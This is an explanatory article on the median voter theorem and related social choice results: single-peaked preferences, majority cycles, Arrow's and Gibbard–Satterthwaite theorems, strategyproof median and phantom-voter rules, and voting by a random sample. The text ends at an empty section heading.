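# The median voter theorem on a line, and what changes when only a random sample votes

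## What does it mean to decide on a line, and when are preferences single-peaked?

The median voter theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision. It applies when the options lie along a line, as budgets, tax rates and closing times do, and every member likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The middle member's favourite then wins a majority vote against any other option. A random sample of the members probably has a different middle member, so a group that lets a sample decide may choose a different point on the line.

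Seven people share an office with one thermostat. Ana would like 18 °C, Ben 19, Chloe 20, Dev 21, Elif 23, Femi 25 and Grace 28. The line is the temperature scale, a person's peak is the temperature they like best, and the median is the middle peak when all seven are put in order. Three people want the room colder than Dev does and three want it warmer, so the median is Dev's peak, 21 °C. The average of the peaks is 22 °C, which is too warm for four of the seven people.

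An odd number of people has one middle peak, while an even number has two, and every point from one to the other is a median. If Grace goes on holiday, the middle peaks of the remaining six are 20 and 21, and any setting between them has three peaks on each side.

### Single-peaked preferences

Besides the seven favourites, the example assumes that Ana, who wants 18, would rather have 20 than 24. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, a survey by Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), gives the exact condition. Given a left-to-right order of the options, a voter whose favourite option, or peak, is p has single-peaked preferences on that order if the voter prefers b to a whenever p < b < a or a < b < p. In other words, of two options on the same side of the peak, the voter prefers the nearer one. A graph of the voter's liking therefore rises to a single peak and then falls.

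An equivalent test is often quicker. A voter's preferences are single-peaked if, for any three options on the line, the voter never ranks the middle one below both of the others, since that would put a valley in the graph. So only the two options at the ends of the line can come last in a single-peaked voter's ranking.

The definition needs only an order of the options, not distances between them. Since a and b lie on the same side of the peak, the "nearer" one is the one between the peak and the other. Preferences also don't have to be symmetric around the peak. Chloe, whose peak is 20, must prefer 21 to 23 and 19 to 17, but if she feels the cold she may prefer 23 to 19, although 23 is three times as far from her peak. The definition doesn't compare discomfort between people either. Grace may be wretched at 21 while Dev hardly notices two degrees either way. The median also depends only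 on the order. If the options are restated as monthly heating bills, which rise faster and faster with the temperature, Dev is still in the middle, but the average bill no longer corresponds to 22 degrees. Any claim about how much a group loses from an outcome needs stronger assumptions, because it requires a measure of distance that can be added across people.

Single-peakedness is a natural assumption for many quantities. As Elkind and colleagues remark, it would be odd for a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20% to have 70% as second choice and 40% as third. But sensible people can have preferences that are not single-peaked. Epple and Romano (2012), in *On The Political Economy Of Educational Vouchers*, consider households that choose a level of public school spending. A household may like high spending best, because it buys a good public school, and low spending next, because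 lower taxes help to pay for a private one. Medium spending can then be the worst of the three, because the household pays higher taxes for a school it still does not want to use. In *Facility Location with Public Locations and Private Doubly-Peaked Costs* (2025), each person on a street wants a new facility at some preferred distance from home. Their preferences have two peaks, one on each side of the house, and a facility right at the house is worse for them than one at either peak.

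### Majority votes, Condorcet winners and cycles

In a two-way majority vote, each voter backs whichever of two options he or she prefers, and the option with more votes wins. An option that beats every other in two-way votes is a Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who argued that a group should choose such an option whenever one exists. A weak Condorcet winner beats or ties with every other option. When an even number of people vote on a line, only a weak Condorcet winner is guaranteed to exist. For example, 20 and 21 tie three to three when Grace is away.

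An option can be the Condorcet winner without having the most first choices. McLean (2019), in *Precursors to Public Choice*, retells a debate in the Roman Senate from about 105 CE over whether to acquit, banish or execute the freedmen of a man found dead. The acquitters, led by Pliny the Younger, were the largest faction but fell short of half, so Pliny pressed for a three-way count. The leader of the faction for execution then led his followers over to the banishers, and banishment won. If, as seems plausible, the senators' preferences were single-peaked from leniency to severity, banishment was the Condorcet winner, because the other two factions both ranked it second and neither had a majority.

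When preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median peak beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. This is the median voter theorem. Without single-peaked preferences, there may be no such option. Suppose three people must set school spending at low (L), middle (M) or high (H). The first has no children and ranks the options L-M-H, from best to worst. The second likes the middle level, would rather see spending rise than fall, and ranks them M-H-L. The third is a parent considering private school and ranks them H-L-M.

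| Vote | Votes for the first option | Votes for the second option | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low against middle | First and third voters | Second voter | Low |
| Middle against high | First and second voters | Third voter | Middle |
| High against low | Second and third voters | First voter | High |

Low beats middle, middle beats high, and high beats low. Lewis Carroll named this pattern a "cycle". Each of the three voters has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences are circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* counts this as one of Condorcet's two most prominent insights. A cycle lets whoever sets the agenda decide the outcome. If the committee votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the chair can get any of the three levels by holding it back for the second vote.

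The cycle arises because the third voter's ranking has two peaks on the line from low to high, one at each end. If this voter had ranked the options H-M-L, middle would have beaten both rivals by two votes to one. Reordering the line does not help. Any single ranking is single-peaked on some order of the options, such as best to worst, but the condition requires one order that works for everybody. On any order, a single-peaked ranking can put only one of the two end options last, and here each of the three options comes last for one of the voters. A voter with two peaks does not always cause a cycle. If two more people with the ranking M-H-L join the committee, middle beats low by three votes to two and high by four to one. Single-peakedness is sufficient to rule out cycles, but not necessary.

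### A population, and a sample that decides for it

A manager can ask seven people for their peaks, but for a city of a million it is easier to describe the peaks by a distribution. Let F(t) be the share of the population with peaks at or below t, and let f be its density, so that a short interval of width h around t holds a share of about f(t)·h of the peaks. The population median, m, is the point with half of the peaks on each side, so F(m) = 1/2. In the office, F jumps from 3/7 to 4/7 at Dev's peak, so it passes 1/2 there.

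Every point t on the line also defines a yes-or-no vote on whether the outcome should lie above t, and in this role t is called a cut point. A share 1 − F(t) of the population has peaks above t, which is a majority when t is below m and a minority when t is above m.

Putting the question to only some of the million saves money and most people's time. One voter among a million also has little reason to study the town's accounts, since that one vote will almost never decide the outcome, while a hundred people can spend a weekend hearing the evidence and arguing about it. Choosing people by chance to handle public business is an old practice. McLean notes that democratic Athens filled most offices by lot and elected people only to posts that called for expertise, such as general and supervisor of the water supply.

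The simplest model of such a body draws k voters at random, with k odd, so that their peaks are k independent draws from F. The middle peak is the sample median, and it becomes the decision for everyone. The voters are drawn by lottery because people who choose to turn up may differ from those who stay at home. Even a fair lottery can miss the median of the whole group. For example, there are 35 ways to draw three of the seven office workers, and Dev, the median of all seven, is the middle one in only 9 of them. Chloe or Elif, his neighbours in the ranking, are in the middle in 16 more, and in the other 10 the thermostat is set to 19 or 25.

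### Galton and Black

The case for the middle value goes back at least to the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who wrote a series of letters to *Nature* in February and March 1907. The first, "One Vote, One Value", considered how a jury should agree on damages, or the council of a society on the size of a grant. Karl Pearson's biography, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, describes the problem as how to draw one conclusion from many estimates when each member ought to have equal authority. Galton chose the median, because a majority would reject any other figure as too low or too high. Pearson's chapter *Statistical Investigations* quotes his complaint that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness."

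In a later letter, *Ballot Box* (1907), Galton added that removing any one value shifts the median by only half a place, while in a short list it may shift the average a good deal. Grace's holiday moves the average from 22 to 21, but the median only from 21 to the interval between 20 and 21. Statisticians now call this property robustness, which is why Levy and Peart reprinted two of the letters in *Galton's Two Papers on Voting as Robust Estimation* (2002).

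The letter best known today, Galton's *Vox Populi* (1907), concerns a contest at Plymouth to guess the dressed weight of an ox. The 787 legible guesses had a median of 1,207 lb, and the true weight was 1,198 lb. The guesses were more spread out on the low side. Galton fitted the lower half to a normal curve with a probable error of 45 lb and the upper half to one of 29 lb. This pulled the average below the median to 1,197 lb, one pound from the true weight. The blog post *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?* records a quarrel over whether the median or the average represents Galton's view. He reported the average but defended the median, and in his memoirs of 1908 he still held that any other value "would be negatived if put to the vote." If the aim is to estimate a fact, the contest favors the average. But Galton's argument is about which value would survive a vote, so it applies equally to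 choosing the size of a grant or a room temperature, where there is no true value to estimate.

Galton also had a way to find the median without asking anyone to name a figure. Pearson reports that in 1899 he proposed fixing two cut points, a sum A and a larger sum B, and counting hands for less than A, for something between, and for more than B. If the members' figures follow a normal curve, A lies α standard deviations below the median and B lies β above it, and a table gives α and β from the counts. The median is then A + (B − A)·α/(α + β). Suppose A is £100, B is £200, 16% of the members want less than A, and 31% want more than B. Then α is about 1, β is about 0.5, and the median is about £167. The method depends on the normal curve, which the Plymouth guesses did not follow.

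Forty-one years after Galton's letters, the Scottish economist Duncan Black turned the idea into a theory of committees. According to Aldrich, in *Duncan Black*, he wanted to analyze politics as economists had analyzed markets, using preference schedules and a notion of equilibrium. The committee's members may sit in one room or, according to a passage in the forum post *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948*, be scattered over the country like the electors of a constituency. They vote on motions already put forward. Black asked which motion could defeat every other, and he expected single-peaked preference curves when the motions were numbers, such as a legal school-leaving age. Vlek (2009), in lecture slides on Black's paper titled *Duncan Black*, notes that Black assumed members vote as they really feel. With an odd number of members and single-peaked curves, the committee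 adopts the median motion. With an even number, the two middle motions may tie, and Black left the choice between them to the chair.

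## Why does the median voter's favourite beat every alternative?

Black proved the median voter theorem in his 1948 paper "On the Rationale of Group Decision-making". He recalls in *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1987 reissue of the 1958 edition) that in 1947 he failed to find a publisher for an early version of his book on committees. At the time, he did not know that the theory had a history.

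The theorem assumes that an odd number of people, n, vote on options that lie on one line, in an order that makes everyone's preferences single-peaked. The group compares options two at a time, and each person votes for the one he or she prefers. The median voter is the person whose peak is in the middle, at number (n + 1)/2 counting from the left. That voter's peak beats every other option.

### Counting the votes

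Five members of a parish council must set the yearly grant to the village library. Their peaks are £10,000, £20,000, £30,000, £60,000 and £100,000, so the median is £30,000. Suppose someone proposes £40,000 instead.

1. The median voter votes for £30,000, which is that member's favourite.
2. The members with peaks at £10,000 and £20,000 do the same. For both of them £30,000 lies between their peak and the rival, so they prefer it.
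3. That makes three votes out of five. In a group of n, the median voter and the (n − 1)/2 people to the left make (n + 1)/2 votes, which is always a majority.

The same argument works against any option above £30,000, because it relied only on £40,000 being more than £30,000. Against an option below £30,000, the majority is the median voter and everyone to the right. No other option beats every alternative, since it would lose to the median voter's favourite.

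| Rival to £30,000 | Certain votes for £30,000 | Certain votes for the rival | Could go either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 30, 60, 100 | 10 | 20 |
| £25,000 | 30, 60, 100 | 10, 20 | nobody |
| £44,000 (the average peak) | 10, 20, 30 | 60, 100 | nobody |
| £100,000 | 10, 20, 30 | 100 | 60 |

(The voters appear by their peaks, in thousands of pounds.)

The outer members can't change the winner by preferring something more extreme. Even if the highest peak were a million pounds, the first three rows of the table would stay the same. Vlek notes that the exact shape of the preference curves doesn't affect the result, a feature Black's theory shares with economics.

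The counting argument works for any group of voters. If only a few people from a large population vote, their sample median beats every rival in that vote, whatever the rest of the population would have preferred.

### An even number of voters

If the member who wants £100,000 resigns, four peaks remain, and the middle two are £20,000 and £30,000. Any two amounts in the interval between them tie, because the two lower members prefer the smaller amount and the two upper members prefer the larger. An amount inside the interval never loses to one outside it, but it may only tie. For example, £25,000 gets at least two votes against £40,000, and the member whose peak is £30,000 could prefer either. So every amount from £20,000 to £30,000 is a weak Condorcet winner, including amounts such as £25,000 that are nobody's favourite.

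If the chair is a member and breaks ties with a casting vote, the effect is the same as counting the chair's peak twice. The number of votes is then odd, so one of the two middle peaks wins outright. The winner is £20,000 if the chair is one of the two lower members, and £30,000 otherwise.

### Why the majority's ranking is consistent

With an odd number of voters, single-peaked preferences also ensure that majority voting ranks the losing options consistently. Majority preference is transitive, meaning that if x beats y and y beats z, x also beats z. Elkind and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose there were a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. One of the three options lies between the other two on the line, and since a cycle has no starting point, we can call that option y. More than half of the voters prefer x to y, and more than half prefer z to x, so at least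 one voter belongs to both majorities. That voter prefers z to x and x to y, and so ranks the middle option below both of the others, which single-peaked preferences rule out.

The three-voter committee on school spending had a cycle because its third member ranked the levels high, low, middle. The proof that middle beats low relies on the votes of the second voter and everyone to the right, but the third voter, who is on the right, votes for low. If this voter ranks the levels high, middle, low instead, the cycle disappears. The majority's ranking becomes middle, high, low, and middle wins whichever pair the committee votes on first.

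Because majority preference is transitive, a committee can find the winner among ten motions in nine votes by dropping the loser of each vote, instead of voting on all 45 pairs.

With an even number of voters, majority voting can fail to produce a transitive ranking of all the options. Suppose two people want a bar to close at 10, with 9 as their second choice and 11 as their last, while two others prefer 11 to 10 and 10 to 9. Closing at 9 ties with 11, and 11 ties with 10, so a transitive ranking would also have 9 tie with 10. Yet all four people prefer 10 to 9. Strict victories still never form a cycle, so the problem arises only with ties.

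### When the option nearer the median loses

When two options are on the same side of the median, the nearer one wins. If both are above it, for example, the median voter and everyone with a lower peak prefer the lower option. When the options are on opposite sides, the one farther from the median can win. Suppose only Ana, Chloe and Femi are in the office, with peaks at 18, 20 and 25 °C, and the thermostat can be set only to 19 or 23. Chloe, the median voter, gets cold easily and prefers 23 to 19, although 19 is nearer her peak. Ana votes for 19 and Femi for 23, so 23 wins by two votes to one.

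The stronger claim, that the option nearer the median wins any two-way vote, needs symmetric preferences, under which a voter always prefers whichever option is nearer their peak, on either side of it. Suppose x is to the left of y. Voters whose peaks lie to the left of the midpoint, (x + y)/2, choose x. If the median is nearer to x, these voters include the median voter and everyone to the left of the median. They are a majority, so x wins. The University of Georgia lecture slides *The Median Voter Theorem (One Dimension)* list symmetry as a fifth assumption for this corollary.

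The slides apply the corollary to the United States Congress. Under a closed rule, which bars amendments, the House must choose between a committee's proposal and the status quo. Suppose the median member wants 50 and the committee proposes 75. The proposal loses to a status quo of 30 or 60, but beats one of 90. Under an open rule, members can amend the bill until it reaches 50. The corollary also gives a reason to expect two candidates who care only about winning to move towards the median.

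Without symmetry, the median voter's second and third choices count no more than anyone else's. Elkind and colleagues give an example with four options, which could be closing times of 9, 10, 11 and midnight. Three voters rank them as follows.

| Rank | First voter | Second voter | Third voter | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 11 | midnight | 9 | 9 |
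| 4 | midnight | 9 | midnight | midnight |

The second voter is the median voter and gets 10 o'clock. But the majority ranks 9 above midnight, although this voter prefers midnight, and no voter has the same ranking as the majority. If 10 and 11 become unavailable, the voters' favourites become 9, midnight and 9, so the second voter is no longer in the middle.

### Arrow's theorem

Black had shown that majority voting works on a line. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method works in general. He looked for a rule that turns every list of individual rankings into one ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for such a rule. Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no rule meets all five.

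Dropping any one condition makes the other four compatible. *Salvaging Majority Rule* (Starr and Kravitz, 2009) gives a rule that satisfies the remaining four in most of these cases, and ordinary majority voting covers the rest.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that meets the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule handles every possible list of individual rankings | Majority voting among an odd number of people with single-peaked preferences |
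| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, never a cycle | Majority voting in general |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group | A fixed ranking written into the constitution |
| Non-dictatorship | No one person's strict preferences always prevail | One person's ranking, as under a king |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's choice between x and y depends only on how people rank x against y | The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in every ranking |

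Single-peakedness drops the first condition, an unrestricted domain. Three people can rank three options without ties in 216 ways, and an unrestricted domain includes the 12 that produce a cycle under majority voting. If the options are low, middle and high, only four of the six possible rankings are single-peaked on that order. Three voters can combine these four in 64 ways, none of which produces a cycle. The restriction is much more severe with more options. On a given order of ten options, only 512 of about 3.6 million rankings are single-peaked. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a related impossibility result about voters who misreport their preferences, also depends on an unrestricted domain.

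Arrow required a rule to work for all possible preferences because a society may have to choose its rule before it knows what its members want. If it already knows something about their preferences, the rule has fewer cases to handle. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2019), in *Arrow on domain conditions*, stress that he spent two chapters of his book on such cases. One chapter discusses Black's single-peaked preferences under the heading of "similarity as the basis of social welfare judgments". The voters in Black's model disagree about which option is best but agree on how the options are ordered along a line. Majority voting then gives a transitive ranking when the number of voters is odd, and it meets Arrow's other conditions whatever the voters' preferences. Arrow conjectured that any solution to the problem depends on this kind of similarity.

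Knowing something about people's preferences does not always remove the impossibility. It survives in Arrow's other chapter, where selfish people divide goods among themselves. Majority voting can also go in circles when people divide a pie. Suppose Ana and Ben have half each and Chloe has nothing. Ana and Chloe can outvote Ben to give Ana two thirds and Chloe one third. Ben and Chloe can then outvote Ana to give Ben one third and Chloe two thirds. Finally, Ana and Ben can vote to return to half each. All three have predictable preferences, since each wants more pie, but no line orders the possible divisions in a way that fits everyone's preferences.

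In *Arrow's Work and the Normative Theory of Committees* (1991), Black described his theory as a "statistical thesis" that the best procedure selects the option members rank highest on average. He accepted more than one procedure because there is more than one kind of average. On a line with an odd number of voters, the choice is easier to defend because one option beats all the others.

### Putting the voters in order instead of the options

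A median voter can also decide the outcome when preferences are not single-peaked, provided the voters can be ordered so that their preferences are single-crossing. This means that, for every pair of options, all the voters who prefer one come before all those who prefer the other. The preference between any two options therefore switches at most once along the order.

Voting on an income tax is the standard example. Suppose that the government taxes every income y at the rate t, pays for the cost of running the system, and shares out the rest equally. If incomes don't respond to the tax, the average income is A, and the cost per person at rate t is c(t), then a person ends up with

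y + t(A − y) − c(t).

Raising the rate from t to a higher rate s changes the payoff of a voter with income y by (s − t)(A − y) − [c(s) − c(t)]. This change is smaller for voters with higher incomes. So if one voter gains from the higher rate, every poorer voter gains too, and preferences are single-crossing when voters are ordered by income. This holds for any cost function c.

Now take three voters with incomes of £10,000, £30,000 and £80,000, an average of £40,000, and a tax office that costs £5,000 per person at any rate above zero. Their final incomes, in thousands of pounds, are:

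| Income before tax | No tax | 20% tax | 40% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 17 |
| 30 | 30 | 27 | 29 |
| 80 | 80 | 67 | 59 |

The middle earner likes a 0% tax best and a 20% tax least, because the 20% tax pays for a tax office but redistributes little. Each of the three rates comes last for one voter, so no order of the rates makes these preferences single-peaked. Even so, 0% beats both other rates by two votes to one, and 40% beats 20% by the same margin, so the majority ranks the rates as the middle earner does.

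Paul Rothstein proved in 1991 that with an odd number of single-crossing voters, the majority ranks every pair of options as the median voter does. For any pair, the voters who agree with the median voter form an unbroken block that includes the median voter and reaches one end of the line, so it contains at least (n + 1)/2 people. With single-peaked preferences, only the median voter's favourite is sure to win. *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single Crossing Property* (2015) contains a near converse. Apart from one special set of four rankings, single-crossing sets are the only ones from which every odd-sized group of voters has a member whose ranking matches the majority's.

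Neither condition implies the other. The tax voters are single-crossing but not single-peaked, and the three people choosing a closing time are single-peaked but not single-crossing, since none of them shares the majority's ranking. In 2011, Barberà and Moreno found a weaker condition, top monotonicity, that covers both cases. Barberà and colleagues explain that it still guarantees that the median of the voters' peaks wins a majority vote, though it places fewer demands on how people rank the options they like less.

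## Can a voter gain by misreporting their peak?

Black assumed that committee members vote honestly, but a member can sometimes get a better result by voting against their true preference. Suppose the chair asks the three people whose votes on school spending ran in a cycle to choose between low and middle, and then between the winner and high. If all three vote honestly, low beats middle and then loses to high, the first voter's last choice. But if the first voter backs middle over low, their favourite, in the opening vote, middle wins and goes on to beat high, so that voter gets their second choice.

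A rule is strategyproof if no voter can gain by reporting a false preference, whatever the other voters report. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It covers rules that pick a single option, accept every possible ranking from every voter, and have at least three possible outcomes. The only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorships, in which one particular voter always gets the possible outcome they like best.

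With only two options, a voter can't gain by misreporting under majority voting, because a false vote can only help the option they like less. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves open how often voters could gain by misreporting and whether they would notice the opportunity. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line, a rule no longer has to accept every ranking, and choosing the median peak gives no voter a reason to misreport.

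### Why lying about a peak does not help

Suppose each person reports a peak and the group adopts the median. In the office, the median of the seven honest reports is 21 °C. Femi, whose peak is 25 °C, would like it warmer, and she could lie in two ways.

- She can report some other temperature above 21, such as 35. Three reports are still above 21 and three below, so the median doesn't move.
- She can report 21 or less. The median then stays at 21 or falls. If she reports 19, it falls to 20, which is worse for her because 21 lies between 20 and her peak.

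The same argument with the directions reversed covers Ana, Ben and Chloe, and Dev already has his favourite temperature, so nobody can gain. The proof uses single-peakedness only once, to show that Femi likes 20 less than 21, and it doesn't need symmetric preferences. Femi doesn't have to guess what her colleagues will write, because the argument holds for any six other reports, honest or not. The argument also uses the fact that moving a report further out on its side of the outcome changes nothing. Border and Jordan called this property "uncompromising" in 1983, and Weymark (2011) builds the general proof on it in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*.

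Strategyproofness guarantees that a voter never does worse by reporting truthfully, but other reports may do equally well. If all seven people report 18, no single person can change the outcome, so nobody gains by switching to the truth, although six of them would like the room warmer. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, points out that median schemes can have untruthful equilibria with the wrong outcome.

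With an even number of voters, there are two middle peaks, and a rule that averages them can reward misreporting. When Grace is away, the middle peaks are 20 and 21. If the manager sets the thermostat halfway, at 20.5, Dev can report 22 and get exactly 21, his peak. Always taking the lower middle report is strategyproof, and so is always taking the higher. But a rule that switches between them depending on the reports is not necessarily strategyproof, as Nakada and Yoshimura (2026) note in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*.

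### The average rewards exaggeration

Three trustees must set a library's weekly opening hours, and their peaks are 30, 40 and 50. Both the median and the average are 40. If they use the average, the trustee who wants 30 hours can report 0, and the outcome becomes (0 + 40 + 50)/3 = 30. If the other two report their true peaks, the trustee who wants 50 can get 50 by reporting 80. If they use the median, the first trustee's report of 0 instead of 30 leaves the outcome at 40.

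With n voters, an exaggeration moves the average by only 1/n of its size, so the same shift takes a larger exaggeration in a larger group. Everyone whose peak differs from the average still gains by exaggerating at least a little. Once several people do so, the result depends on how extreme a report the rules allow. Galton complained that the average gives power to cranks, and it also gives sensible people a reason to report extreme peaks.

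### Groups cannot gain either

Femi and Grace both want the room warmer than 21, so they might try to coordinate, but they can't succeed under the median. To raise the outcome above 21, a majority of the reports must be above 21. Four people have peaks at 21 or below, so at least one of them would have to report something higher and would end up with a warmer room than they want. No group can therefore change the outcome without making at least one of its members worse off.

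This property is group strategyproofness. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, in *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026), define a group as manipulating a rule only if every member gains. They note that on single-peaked preferences, any strategyproof rule is also group strategyproof. The argument about the office is slightly stronger, because it also rules out a pact in which some members gain and none lose.

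This result doesn't rule out bribes. Grace could pay Dev to report 23, which would move the median to 23. Dev would then care about money as well as temperature, so a line could no longer represent his preferences.

### Moulin's phantom voters

Rules other than the median can also be strategyproof. For example, a group could always adopt the lowest reported peak, and the proof for Femi would work with small changes. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin found every strategyproof rule that is also anonymous and efficient. A rule is anonymous if swapping two people's reports never changes the outcome. It is efficient if it never picks an option when everyone prefers the same alternative, which on a line means that the outcome is never below the lowest peak or above the highest.

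Moulin's theorem applies to n voters with single-peaked preferences. A rule is strategyproof, anonymous and efficient exactly when it takes the median of the n reported peaks and n − 1 fixed numbers:

outcome = median(x₁, …, xₙ, b₁, …, bₙ₋₁).

Here x₁ to xₙ are the voters' reported peaks, and b₁ to bₙ₋₁ are the fixed peaks of the phantom voters, which the rule's designer chooses before anyone votes. Together there are 2n − 1 numbers, which is odd, so there is always a single middle one. For example, if three trustees are choosing how many hours a library will open, from 0 to 100, the rule needs two phantoms. With honest reports of 30, 40 and 50, the results are as follows.

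| Phantoms | All five numbers in order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 100 | 0, 30, 40, 50, 100 | 40, the plain median |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 30, 40, 50 | 30, the lowest peak |
| 100 and 100 | 30, 40, 50, 100, 100 | 50, the highest peak |
| 35 and 35 | 30, 35, 35, 40, 50 | 35, a phantom's peak |
| 45 and 60 | 30, 40, 45, 50, 60 | 45, a phantom's peak |

The designer can select any order statistic, meaning the peak at a chosen place in the ranking, by placing phantoms at the ends of the line and taking the median. To pick the k-th lowest of n peaks, the designer puts n − k phantoms at the bottom and k − 1 at the top. Suppose nine councillors want the highest tax rate that is no higher than six of their peaks. That rate is the fourth-lowest peak, so the designer puts five phantoms at the bottom and three at the top.

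Phantoms placed at a status quo protect it. If all six phantoms in the office are at 22 °C, the outcome is 22 unless everyone wants to move in the same direction. If they are at 16 instead, all seven people want more heat, and the temperature rises to 18, the peak nearest to 16. Spreading the phantoms out gives weaker protection. With two at 22, two at the bottom of the scale and two at the top, the temperature falls below 22 only if at least five of the seven people want a colder room. Only four do, so the outcome is 22, although the median of the seven peaks is 21.

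The outcome lies above a cut point t if at least n of the 2n − 1 peaks and phantoms do. Each phantom above t counts as a permanent yes vote, so the number of real voters needed is n minus the number of phantoms above t. With both library phantoms at 35, one trustee can push the outcome above any cut point below 35, but all three must agree to push it above 35 or any higher point. A phantom rule therefore amounts to a set of yes-or-no votes, one at each cut point, whose quotas never fall as the cut point rises.

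### Why there are no other rules

Weymark derives Moulin's theorem from a more general result, but a direct sketch is shorter. Weymark shows that a strategyproof and efficient rule depends only on the reported peaks, so we can ignore the rest of each ranking. Let L and H be the lowest and highest options.

1. Let bₖ be the outcome when k voters report L and the other n − k report H. Because the rule is anonymous, it doesn't matter which voters report L. Efficiency requires b₀ = H and bₙ = L. The designer remains free to choose b₁ to bₙ₋₁, which can only fall or stay level as k rises.
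2. Suppose a voter's peak p is above the outcome x, and that a different report p′, also above x, would change the outcome to y. If y is below x, a voter whose true peak is p′ would gain by reporting p. If y is above x, some voter with a peak at p prefers y to x, and would gain by reporting p′. A strategyproof rule allows neither, so the outcome can't change. The same goes for peaks below x.
3. Now take any set of reports with outcome x, where i peaks lie below x and j lie exactly at x. By step 2, moving the lower reports to L and the higher ones to H leaves the outcome at x. If the j voters at x also report H, the outcome becomes bᵢ, which can't be below x, or a voter with a peak at H would gain by reporting x. Likewise, if they report L, the outcome becomes bᵢ₊ⱼ, which can't be above x.
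4. At or below x there are i + j reports and the n − i − j phantoms from bᵢ₊ⱼ to bₙ₋₁, which makes n numbers. At or above x there are n − i reports and the i phantoms from b₁ to bᵢ, which also makes n. With 2n − 1 numbers in all, x must be their median.

If we drop the efficiency requirement, b₀ and bₙ are no longer fixed, so the rule has n + 1 phantoms instead of n − 1, and the outcome always lies between bₙ and b₀. For example, if the landlord insists on a temperature from 19 to 22, four phantoms at 19 and four at 22 give the office's median, or the nearest limit if the median is outside that range. If all seven people want 25, they get 22, which is inefficient because they would all prefer something warmer. Eight phantoms at 20 fix the temperature at 20 whatever anyone reports. This version of the theorem also has to assume that the rule depends only on the peaks or, equivalently, as Weymark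 shows, that the possible outcomes leave no gaps in the line.

Without anonymity, some voters' reports can carry more weight than others, so the rule needs a separate number for every subset of voters, 2ⁿ in all. From 1954 the consortium of companies that produced Iran's oil set its yearly output by a rule of this type. Each company's weight was its fixed share, and the output was the highest level such that companies with at least 70% of the weight had voted for that level or more.

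### The same schemes in the Soviet Union

Soviet researchers arrived at median schemes from a different problem. In 1969, V. N. Burkov founded the theory of active systems at the Institute of Control Sciences. The theory deals with organisations in which a governing body plans the work of people with their own aims. One topic was "active expertise", in which experts report estimates between a minimum and a maximum, and a procedure such as averaging combines them. An expert who wants a higher result then inflates their estimate.

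Burkov's Soviet school worked out where the result would settle if every expert reported strategically, and designed a rule that computes the same result directly from the true peaks. The rule needs only the outcomes that the original procedure gives when k experts report the minimum and the rest report the maximum. These outcomes are the numbers b₁ to bₙ₋₁ in Moulin's theorem, and Novikov, a member of the school, shows that the rule gives the median of the peaks and these numbers. When the original procedure is averaging, the numbers are evenly spaced phantoms.

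According to Novikov, the Soviet and Western traditions did not cite each other in their early years, and the Soviet school acknowledges that the Western result on this problem appeared first. The Soviet school's standard reference is a 1989 monograph, published nine years after Moulin's paper.

### When preferences are not single-peaked

The household that likes high spending on schools best, low next and middle least can gain by misreporting its peak. The other two committee members have peaks at low and middle, so honest reports give a median of middle, which this household likes least. If it reports low, the median becomes low, its second choice.

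Bhattacharya and Pramanik (2026), in *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains*, study the two "extreme rules" on a line, which adopt either the lowest or the highest reported peak. They assume that every option is the favourite in at least one permitted preference, and prove that both rules are strategyproof if and only if all the permitted preferences are single-peaked on that line. So if any permitted preference is not single-peaked, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting under at least one of the two rules. They prove the result more generally for trees.

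Suppose a voter's peak is t, but the voter prefers a to b, where a < b < t. Let everyone else report b. Under the lowest-peak rule, an honest report gives b and a report of a gives a, so the voter gains by lying. The same is true of the plain median with an odd number of voters, if half of the others report a and half report b. So a group that uses the median can count on strategyproofness only if it is sure that nobody has a preference like the household's.

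But the household must know both of the other ballots to be sure that its lie won't hurt it. If it had seen only one, the other might have been for high, and an honest report would then have won the household its favourite. Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, asks how many other ballots a voter must see before a lie becomes safe, meaning that it might help and can't hurt, whatever the remaining ballots contain. For a phantom rule with n − 1 phantoms, the answer is one plus the number of phantoms at the bottom of the line or the number at the top, whichever is smaller. Under the lowest-peak rule, a single ballot can be enough. Under the plain median with odd n, the voter must see (n + 1)/2 ballots, or 51 in a sample of 101.

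Yoshimura shows that this is the highest number possible for any anonymous rule that uses only first choices, always adopts a unanimous favourite, and never drops the current winner because a voter switches to it. By another standard measure, which compares rules by the preferences that could ever make lying profitable, the plain median is among the most manipulable phantom rules. Both results can hold because a lie can be profitable for voters with many different preferences and still require a lot of information.

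Groups can gain by misreporting more easily than single voters can. Suppose the committee member who ranks the levels low, middle, high cooperates with the household. If they report honestly, the median will be whatever the third member reports, which could be middle. If both report low, the outcome is certain to be low, which both prefer to middle. They don't need to know the third ballot to do this. Arribillaga and colleagues show that when an odd number of voters use a rule that always adopts a majority's first choice, as the median does, the smallest group that can ever recognise such an opportunity has (n + 1)/2 members, a bare majority that could force any outcome it liked.

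### A case for the median without strategic voters

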